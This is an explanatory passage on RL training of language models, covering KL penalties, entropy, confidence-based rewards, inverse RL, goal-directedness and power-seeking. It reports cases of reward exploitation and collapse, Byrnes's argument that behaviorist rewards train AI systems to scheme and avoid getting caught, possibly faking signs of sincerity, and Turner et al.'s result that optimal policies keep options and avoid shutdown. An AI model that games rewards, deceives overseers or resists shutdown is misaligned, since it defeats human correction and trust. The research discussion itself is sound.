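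A real network may not be able to represent this distribution exactly, so a very small β may not be ideal. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. The first is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the three answers in the right proportions. The second is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives one answer with probability 0.88. The first has the higher J when β is above about 0.064, and the second does when β is below that. Dymetman argues that this is why reducing β can drive a network towards a few correct answers, even though the theoretical optimum keeps them all.

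Even the theoretical optimum can lack variety. When two solutions have equal scores, π* preserves their ratio in π₀. If the reference policy writes one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, π* does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that common settings, including weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards, tend to produce concentrated target distributions. It proposes MARA, a method that aims to cover all the high-reward solutions evenly.

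### Recent practice

DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, used GRPO, whose objective includes the KL penalty, but many recipes now omit it. RLHF Book reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. TMax's developers, who train agents to work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

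Without the penalty, the Bayesian identity no longer applies, and because the verifier's reward is fixed, the objective is ordinary reward maximisation. The trained model may still fall short of the optimum or stay close to where it started. RLHF Book cites evidence that models trained on their own samples tend to find solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty. Many training recipes also limit how far the policy can move from the one that generated the training samples, which restricts individual updates but doesn't change which policy is best.

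Some recipes keep a KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. Zhang and colleagues do this periodically, and report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a recipe without the penalty, on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Updating the reference also changes the long-run objective. If the two-text model reached the best policy in each round and used it as the next reference, the probability of B would rise from 0.451 after the first round to 0.858 after the second and 0.978 after the third. Each round is a Bayesian update, but repeating it with the same reward moves the policy towards plain reward maximisation.

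*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, while a penalty towards a constant reference, the original model, preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The paper suggests that reports about the penalty conflict because it helps when the original model is already capable and limits improvement when that model is weak.

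*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found a similar contrast between tasks. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with penalties of different strengths and compared them with replay, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On PantryPlan, where the original model's outputs were already varied, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.931, against 0.557 for replay. The model also solved slightly more problems within eight attempts with this penalty than with replay, 82.5 against 79.7 per cent. On MathIR, the same penalty again produced more diversity than replay, but the model solved only 20.7 per cent of problems, compared with 81.6 per cent with replay.

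### What happens to entropy

Training with verifiable rewards often makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this a central paradox of the method. The likely cause is that the model's attempts become less varied, and repeated attempts help less when they are nearly the same.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain why entropy tends to fall. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first to 0.92 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.28, while raising the second to 0.12 increases it to 0.37. Entropy therefore falls when training mostly favours words that were already likely. This is common when the original model is good at the task, and it can happen without any error in the reward or the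 gradient.

Software details can make the fall steeper. Many algorithms use clipping, which ignores changes in a word's probability beyond a limit. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding to a common 16-bit number format makes increases reach their limit too early and decreases too late, which holds back unlikely words. Correcting numerical problems of this kind was enough for a model to score 79 per cent on the normal test of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps, and 71 per cent on its harder test. DAPO's clipping has the opposite effect on unlikely words, because it allows larger increases than decreases.

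Petrenko and colleagues also tested methods that adjust training to keep entropy near a target. Models trained this way performed better and could still learn when moved to a new task. One of the methods, REPO, controls entropy by changing how much credit each action receives, so it can reintroduce a policy-dependent term into training after the KL penalty has been removed.

Across their runs, test accuracy was higher when entropy had been higher over the whole of training, and changes in entropy in the last few steps made little difference. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found no simple relation between entropy and accuracy at the end of training. In its experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Clip-Cov method finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov had more entropy late in training but not the best accuracy. The two findings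 are compatible, because a model can explore widely at first and settle on good answers later. Average entropy is also a crude measure, since it combines successful and failed answers and counts variation in formatting as well as in reasoning.

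## Rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities

Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty, but a language model's own probabilities can also form part or all of the reward. Some researchers reward responses to which the model gave a low probability, and others reward responses to which it gave a high one. In their simplest forms, the two rewards differ only in sign.

### Paying for surprise

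Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for curiosity-driven exploration), add a surprisal bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer. For a response y of T tokens to a prompt x, the bonus is the average surprisal per token:

B = −(1/T) ln π(y|x).

A model could collect this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it. If r is the reward for correctness, the total is

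r + ω × min( |r|/κ, αB ),

where α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that can change during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, α and ω are both 1, and κ = 2. The bonus can then never exceed 0.5.

| | Average surprisal 0.2 | Average surprisal 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.8 | −0.5 |

A wrong answer's total reward is at most −0.5, however improbable the answer is. Among both right and wrong answers, the less probable ones get a higher total. An entropy bonus doesn't make this distinction at a given token, because the entropy is the same whichever token the model picks.

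Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The bonus raised the model's average score on four tests from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. Its scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition for strong school students, each rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one extra problem per attempt at a year's 30 problems. The chance of solving a 2024 problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent.

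The gain depended on reducing ω over time. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2 per cent. The best schedule kept the weight high early and then removed the bonus abruptly. The bonus therefore seems to work as a temporary aid to exploration.

The bonus also affected how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy. In ordinary training, right answers at first had lower surprisal than wrong ones, but this gap closed as training went on. The bonus preserved the gap, which rewards for confidence rely on.

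### Paying for confidence

A reward for confidence can be computed without reference answers. Its designers assume that a model tends to be more confident when it is right, so that rewarding confidence will also favour correct responses.

Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses self-certainty as the reward, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses negative entropy. Agarwal and colleagues' EM-RL has two versions, one using negative entropy and the other the log-probability of the response. In TTRL, from Zuo and colleagues, the model answers each problem N times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

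In the table, pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, H is entropy and U is the uniform distribution. The last two columns show the rewards when the model replies "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4.

| Reward | Formula | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (CDE, before the cap) | −(1/T) ln π(y\|x) | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Log-probability (EM-RL) | (1/T) ln π(y\|x) | −0.51 | −0.92 |
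| Negative entropy (RENT, EM-RL) | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖pₜ) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 1 for the most common of N answers, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row assumes that A wins the vote. With only eight answers, B would win outright 17 per cent of the time. Given the whole batch of answers, the vote is a fixed reward, but the other four rewards are still policy-dependent.

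Negative entropy and self-certainty give both replies the same reward, because they depend on the whole distribution and not on the token the model picked. An algorithm such as GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards, would learn nothing from them here. In longer responses, these two rewards work by favouring early tokens that lead to more confident distributions later.

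The first results were encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with self-certainty as the reward. The model's score on MATH500, which has 500 test problems, rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent. A model trained using GRPO with an answer key scored 63.6 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the self-certainty model improved from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while the model trained with the answer key scored 8.5 per cent.

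### What repeated updates do

For a fixed reward r and a KL penalty of weight β for departing from the current policy π, the optimal new policy is π′ ∝ π exp(r/β). Real training takes many small steps, but we can see roughly how it behaves by applying this update in full, recomputing the reward under the new policy, and repeating.

If the reward is ln π and β = 1, then exp(r) = π, so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1.

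| Round | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

This calculation does not use the correct answer, so the average reward rises by the same amount whether A or B is correct. Accuracy rises from 60 to 96 per cent if A is correct and falls from 40 to 4 per cent if B is correct.

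With the opposite sign, the reward is the surprisal, r = −log π, so exp(r) = 1/π, which cancels the old probabilities. The policy becomes uniform after one round and stays uniform, because both replies then have the same reward.

Recomputing the reward speeds up the sharpening. The odds in favour of A are squared each round, going from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6. A reward frozen at the starting policy would only multiply them by 1.5 per round, so the model would need three rounds instead of two to raise the probability of A to 0.84. With the surprisal bonus, recomputing stops the policy at uniform. A frozen bonus would push it past uniform, lowering the probability of A to 0.4 after two rounds and 0.31 after three.

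A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original policy can also stop the sharpening. If that policy remains the reference and β = 2, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.69, and sharpening further would lower the objective. If β is 1 or less, the best policy always answers A.

### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves a version of this result for majority voting. Each completed update multiplies the probability of every response with the winning answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. In the example with β = 1, the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three updates.

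The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes at least some minimum amount of progress. Under these assumptions, the total probability of the winning answer approaches 1. If every update is complete, the probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, and partial updates make this slower. In the limit, the different ways of reaching the winning answer keep their original proportions, so the result is the original policy conditioned on agreement with the original majority. Dymetman's limit for a verifier's reward is similar but conditions on correctness.

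To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 answers per vote. The winning answer for each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to above 98 per cent after 50 steps. Their other experiments mostly used eight answers per vote, so chance had much more influence on the winner.

He and colleagues only sketch a proof for log-probability and similar rewards. They argue that a more probable response earns a higher reward, which makes it still more probable. This argument doesn't apply to self-certainty, because an improbable response can also have sharply peaked next-token distributions.

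*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate proof that self-certainty lowers entropy. But its proof differentiates the reward, whereas Intuitor treats the reward as a constant and uses only the policy-gradient term. The difference matters in practice, because Zhao and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they optimised self-certainty directly as a loss.

### Early gains and later collapse

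He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on the same 17,000 problems that Dai et al. used. At first, the model did at least as well as one trained with an answer key. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising.

They looked for settings that would prevent this, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers across five confidence rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even training with the most stable settings combined collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

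The rewards failed in different ways. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a twenty-token one gets 0.12. Rewards that average entropy or log-probability over tokens led to repetition. If a model writes 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 and then 900 repetitive ones with an entropy of 0.01, its average drops to 0.06.

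The sharpening theorem explains only part of this pattern. If the majority answers stayed the same throughout training, accuracy on the training problems would approach the share of problems on which the original majority answer was right. Suppose there are ten problems with two possible answers each, and the model initially gives the majority answer with probability 0.6. Accuracy would rise from 52 to 60 per cent if that answer is right on six problems and fall from 48 to 40 per cent if it is right on four, but it would not approach zero in either case.

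He and colleagues define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agree with the answer key. With settings chosen to speed up training, all seven models they tested collapsed within 200 steps. For a model whose majority answer was often right at the start, the winning answers must have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. A likely reason is that one network answers all the problems, so training on some of them changes its answers to others. The model can therefore learn habits that produce agreement on every problem, such as, in the extreme case, always answering 7.

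### Formatting and reasoning

Part of the early gain can come from better answer formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH training problems with self-certainty as the reward. Its score on MATH500 rose from 52.4 to 58.3 per cent in 20 steps, then fell to 45.4 per cent by step 80. To find out why, they also counted correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because they weren't in the required box.

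| Training steps | Right, in the box | Right, not in the box | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The model solved slightly fewer problems after 20 steps than before training, but it boxed nearly all of its answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. They counted words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction in a chain of reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 steps. This helped at first, because the original model sometimes found the right answer and then kept checking until it ran out of space. Later in training, the model tended to commit to its first idea.

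The same training can therefore raise scores on one test and lower them on another. Training Qwen3-4B with negative entropy as the reward raised its score from 59.1 to 78.8 per cent on MATH500 but lowered it from 50.0 to 30.8 per cent on AIME 2025. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME, so brevity probably helped more on MATH500.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the formatting explanation by training models with a reward for correct format alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, scored 11.0 per cent on AIME 2024 at first, 15.6 per cent after training with the format reward, and 27.0 per cent after training with negative entropy. On MATH500, it scored 77.4 per cent with the format reward and 82.3 per cent with negative entropy. Formatting therefore can't account for all of the gain from negative entropy.

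However, these models trained on the test problems, though without the answers. Only GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had separate training problems, and there the format reward did as well as negative entropy (91.3 and 91.1 per cent). The model already scored 90.6 per cent before training, so that comparison is weak evidence on its own. When Zhang and colleagues used self-certainty to train a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the MATH training problems, its MATH500 score fell from 63.6 to 49.6 per cent in 80 steps.

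### Small sets of problems

These experiments used different numbers of training problems, 30 in AIME 2024 and 7,500 in the MATH training set. He et al. varied this number from 32 to 16,384 while keeping training at 600 steps. Training with majority voting remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more.

They suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems through small, local changes, but has to change its general behaviour to become certain about thousands. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference seems small to explain why one model stays stable and another collapses, so the explanation remains tentative.

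In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the model had settled on a wrong answer to every one, yet its scores on two separate competition tests had improved. Right answers to the training problems can hardly explain the improvement, because only one or two of the votes were right at a few early steps, and none were later. Better formatting is one possible cause. He and colleagues suggest instead that sharpening carries over to other problems and helps on those where the model's most common answer is right.

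These results favour using confidence rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the problems it has to solve. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off.

### The starting model

The starting model also matters. With majority voting, more than 80 per cent of rewards stayed correct throughout training for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

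He and colleagues turned this into a test for choosing models. They counted how many steps each of seven models lasted before collapse. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, which used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test.

Durability on one task may not carry over to another. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same DeepSeek model on 6,753 programming problems with confidence rewards. They left out voting because two correct programs can look quite different, which makes agreement hard to define.

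GRPO with test cases reached 15.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench after 100 steps. Negative entropy reached 16.6 per cent by step 30 but then declined, and self-certainty had fallen to 9.3 per cent by step 200. By step 100, average responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under all four confidence rewards that Jin and colleagues tried, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO.

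Jin and colleagues also tested whether confidence training could serve as a first stage before GRPO. After 50 steps with self-certainty, a further 40 steps of GRPO brought the model to 15.1 per cent, about the same as GRPO from scratch. After 105 steps with self-certainty, the same 40 steps of GRPO brought it to only 12.0 per cent, because the model's responses to each problem had become too similar for GRPO to learn much from comparing them.

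Training directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The score of the model trained with self-certainty still fell from 16 to 10 per cent on those problems. The small-set exception may therefore depend on the task and the reward as well as the number of problems.

### Two ways for a reward to go wrong

A fixed reward can also rise while performance falls, but for a different reason. In the earlier example, a useless sentence scores 1,000 by mistake. That score is wrong before training begins and never changes, so a developer who happened to check the sentence at the start would have found the problem.

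With a confidence reward, the score of the same wrong answer can change during training. If A is the wrong answer in the earlier example, its reward rises from −0.51 to −0.04 in three rounds. A check before training may show that the reward usually ranks right answers above wrong ones, but this can stop being true later. Jin and colleagues found that confidence training raised the scores of both right and wrong programs, so self-certainty separated them less well than in a model trained with test cases.

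Computing a confidence reward with a frozen model makes it a fixed reward, with the weaknesses that brings. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty under the current policy with self-certainty under a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates with the frozen copy, the policy learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scores came from the current policy.

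Zhao and colleagues conclude that letting the reward change with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. Their experiment supports this for one trick and one length of training. But Zhang and colleagues' model declined after 20 steps, even though its scores also came from the current policy and its training used the same base model, MATH problems and KL weight. Neither paper explains the difference.

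Rewards based on majority votes can also fail when the votes are frozen. He et al. collected one set of votes on 1,024 problems and updated the policy 1,024 times without voting again. The reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition tests dropped to zero. Making that many updates from old samples is extreme, but the result shows that this kind of collapse can happen even with a fixed reward.

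### Checks outside the model

He and colleagues argue that rewards from outside the model are a better basis for long training. A program that runs code or checks a formal proof scores an output the same way no matter how confident the model was, so the model can't raise its reward just by becoming more confident. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

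The supporting experiment by He and colleagues is a weaker test than this argument suggests. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Its solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The reward came from the model's own judgement of whether its solution was correct, so a model that approved everything it wrote would have received the maximum reward.

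Two small Qwen models nevertheless did much better with this reward than with log-probability. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model went from just over 60 per cent correct to more than 80 per cent. Its judgements also depended less on the wording of the request to check. The experiment supports the idea that a model can learn from its own checks when checking is much easier than solving, but it doesn't test a check that the model can't influence.

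CDE computes rewards from both an answer key and the model's own probabilities. The answer key determines whether a response's reward is positive or negative. If the cap on surprisal's effect is tight enough, surprisal can change only the size of the reward, so a model can't get a positive reward for a wrong answer by becoming more or less confident in it.

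## Inferring what an agent wants

So far we have started with a reward and worked out the behaviour. An observer often has to infer the reward from the behaviour instead. For example, someone might watch a robot search for cans 73 times in every 100 and wait the other 27, and want to know its reward.

The inferred gap in reward between searching and waiting depends on the kind of reward the observer assumes. If the robot maximises its task reward plus a surprisal bonus, its best policy is a softmax, and the log-odds of searching equal the gap in task reward divided by α. The robot searches 73% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(73/27), or about 1. Searching must then earn about 1 more than waiting if α = 1, and about 2 more if α = 2. If the robot instead maximises a fixed reward exactly, it chooses both actions some of the time only if they earn the same, so the gap is zero.

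An experiment can answer this question, but watching the robot for longer won't. Suppose the observer adds 1.5 to the reward for waiting and lets the robot adjust.

| Assumed objective | Implied gap in favour of searching | Probability of searching after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward plus surprisal, α = 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Reward plus surprisal, α = 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Fixed reward, maximised exactly | 0 | 0 |

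The experiment works only if the extra 1.5 is in the same units as the robot's own reward. An engineer who controls the reward signal can ensure this, but a biologist rewarding a mouse with cheese usually can't.

### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

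To get further, the observer needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a behavioural model and analyse the three most common ones:

- Optimality: the agent takes only actions that are best under a fixed reward.
- Boltzmann rationality: the agent's action probabilities are a softmax of the values that the actions would have if it acted optimally afterwards. It pursues a fixed reward but makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer.
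- Causal entropy maximisation: the agent maximises reward plus α times its policy's entropy, which is the surprisal bonus under another name.

For a single decision, the second and third models make the same predictions. A robot that waits 27 per cent of the time by mistake looks just like one that waits that often because waiting earns a larger bonus.

Both models confound the size of the reward with a temperature, and Skalse and Abate show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent's policy changes continuously with its reward and gives every action some probability, but doesn't depend on the reward's scale. If we shrink a reward towards zero, the policy stays the same, so by continuity it must equal the policy for a reward of zero. This is true of every reward, so the agent behaves the same way whatever its reward is.

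### Mistakes or a bonus

When an agent makes more than one decision, mistakes and bonuses can have different effects. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three roads with the same reward lead from A to B. Two share their first stretch and then fork, while the third is separate throughout. The two options at A are equally good to a Boltzmann-rational driver, who therefore takes the separate road half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. For any positive α, a driver with a surprisal bonus takes each road a third of the time, because the fork offers another choice and is therefore worth an extra α ln 2.

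Ziebart and colleagues tested the two models on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model that spreads probability evenly over equally good routes matched 78.8 per cent of the drivers' actual routes by distance, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann model. It also gave the actual routes a higher probability on average.

This doesn't show that taxi drivers value being unpredictable. Ziebart and colleagues maximise entropy to avoid attributing preferences to the drivers that the data don't support, so the entropy represents the observer's ignorance. The model also describes all 25 drivers with one set of preferences. If each driver always took their own favourite road, the pooled record would still look random, even though each driver's choices were fully predictable.

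The three-road example also assumes that the observer knows the roads have equal rewards. Otherwise, the even split could also come from a Boltzmann-rational driver who gets an extra reward of α ln 2 for taking the road that forks. Skalse and Abate note that every policy that gives each action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, so a fixed reward can explain any such policy in a single environment. The observer has to change the environment to tell the two explanations apart. If roadworks close one of the roads beyond the fork, the driver with the surprisal bonus will take the separate road half the time, while the driver with a fixed reward for the forking road will still take the separate road only a third of the time.

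### What remains hidden

Even an observer who has the right behavioural model and knows α can't recover every detail of the reward. In the simplified robot world with γ = 1/2, searching earns 3, waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0. If searching instead earned 5 and recharging earned −4, every policy would have the same return as before, with or without the surprisal bonus. For example, "always search" would still return 4 and "always wait" would still return 2. The observer therefore can't tell whether the robot is indifferent to recharging or averse to it.

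This kind of change is called potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In the example, Φ is 4 for a low battery and 0 for a high one.

An observer also can't infer the rewards for events that never happen. If every search drains the battery, the observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour what it would earn for a search that left the battery full. More generally, when an action has several possible outcomes, the observer can learn only the average reward over them.

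Skalse and Abate prove that, under both the Boltzmann and entropy models, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order, so not knowing which one is correct is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Under the optimality model, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the others rank.

The ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred reward under different conditions. If the discount factor in the robot's world rises from 0.5 to 0.9, "always search" returns 15.8 and "always wait" returns 10 under the original reward. Under the other version, "always search" returns only 7.4, so waiting is better. Skalse and Abate prove that any change to the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can break the equivalence between rewards, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. In the worst case,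 the rewards end up as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure allows, though a typical case may be much milder.

A wrong behavioural model can lead to wrong inferences even in the original environment. If the agent receives a surprisal bonus, an observer who assumes the wrong α still ranks policies correctly by task reward, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the entropy model, this is the only error about the agent that is guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking. No error has that guarantee under the optimality model.

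In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate note that this problem arises partly because an entropy maximiser may be very likely to take actions that are bad for the task. For example, the agent in the doorway described earlier nearly always chose the room with four actions and no task reward. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that this room had the higher task reward.

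### Measuring goal-directedness

One can ask how well any goal explains an agent's behaviour, rather than which goal the agent has. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes a policy and a utility function, which assigns a fixed value to each outcome. For each achievable level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that reaches it. The agent's goal-directedness is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to its actions, minus the average log-probability of those actions under uniformly random choice.

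The paper's example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends only on how well the cheese explains the mouse's movements.

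Fitting the level of competence makes the score independent of the utility's scale. Suppose we instead put the utility into a softmax with a temperature of 1, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the predicted probability of getting it would be 0.88. Doubling the utility would raise this to 0.98, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed although its behaviour hadn't changed.

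The score can be misleadingly low for an agent with a surprisal bonus. The robot that searches with probability 0.731 maximises its own objective, yet it scores only 0.11 for the task. A robot whose only reward is the bonus searches with probability 0.5 and scores 0 for every utility function. The measure can't represent surprisal as a goal, because its utility functions assign values to outcomes, not to the probabilities that produced them. It uses entropy only to describe behaviour the goal doesn't explain.

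The score can also point to a goal that isn't in the reward. The agent in the doorway would score about 0.56 for a utility function that favours the room with four actions. Its reward function has no term for being in that room, but the room gives it more choices and therefore more surprisal.

MacDermott and colleagues treat their measure of goal-directedness as evidence about goals and warn that a low score doesn't prove an agent has none. The score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. If utility functions can score the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. They therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

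One grid-world experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's goal-directedness score for the task fell, since more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed higher in a search over many utility functions, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better than the reward it was maximising.

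### Goals about choosing

A surprisal bonus depends on how the robot chooses its actions, whereas a reward for collecting cans depends on the state of the office. Two offices with the same robots, batteries and cans can therefore differ in how much surprisal the robots have earned.

To see the difference, suppose the robot has a machine that prints "search" with probability 0.731 and "wait" otherwise. If the robot always obeys the printout, its mixture of searching and waiting stays the same. But each action is now certain given the printout, so it earns no surprisal, and the robot's expected total drops from 1.313 to 0.731. A robot that cared only about the mixture would lose nothing by obeying.

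*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) makes a similar distinction, calling a reward behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's externally visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores are behaviorist, and so are the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, since they score the chatbot's text. Byrnes thinks that many human social and moral drives aren't behaviorist, because the brain's reward system responds partly to what a person is thinking.

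The surprisal bonus is non-behaviorist because it depends on the probability of an action, which isn't visible from outside. But a non-behaviorist reward isn't always policy-dependent. For example, a reward can be the error of a separate network that predicts the next state. This reward depends on what that network has learned as well as on visible events, but it is fixed given a complete training record. A penalty for patterns of internal activity that accompany lying could give different rewards to two agents whose action probabilities are identical in every situation, which the surprisal bonus could not do. Whether such a penalty counts as fixed depends on whether the record includes the agent's internal activity.

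Byrnes uses the distinction to argue that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI systems that secretly look for chances to misbehave. A reward based only on behavior can punish lying only when somebody detects it, so Byrnes argues that training teaches a system to avoid getting caught. One commenter replied that oversight needn't be perfect, only good enough that the system can't systematically exploit it.

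Access to an agent's internal states wouldn't necessarily help. A developer who learns that a lie had a probability of 0.1 still doesn't know whether the agent was trying to deceive. Byrnes says that curiosity, his main example of a non-behaviorist reward, makes the problem harder, and he accepts in the comments that the pessimistic argument applies to it too. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on which internal facts determine the reward, and a surprisal bonus is based on the wrong ones.

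### Options as a means or an end

Agents with a surprisal bonus keep their options open, but so do many agents with fixed rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best return an agent could get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. They leave out the starting state's reward, which the agent can't control, and rescale the rest to an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one and gets 2/3 on average.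 With n such states to choose from, the average is n/(n+1).

The argument about "most" reward functions uses symmetry. If the states to the right of a junction include a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. The reverse isn't always possible. Some reward functions still favour having no options, such as one that rewards only the state where the agent has shut down.

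Under a fixed reward, options are valuable for what they lead to, but the surprisal bonus makes choosing among them valuable in itself. Suppose an agent has one door and can give up some reward to have three. The table shows the most reward it would give up if it chooses only once.

| What the doors lead to | Fixed reward | Reward plus surprisal, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with random rewards from 0 to 1, which the agent learns before choosing | 0.25 | 1.13 |
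| A room worth 1, which it can already reach, and two worth 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| The same room | 0 | 1.10 |

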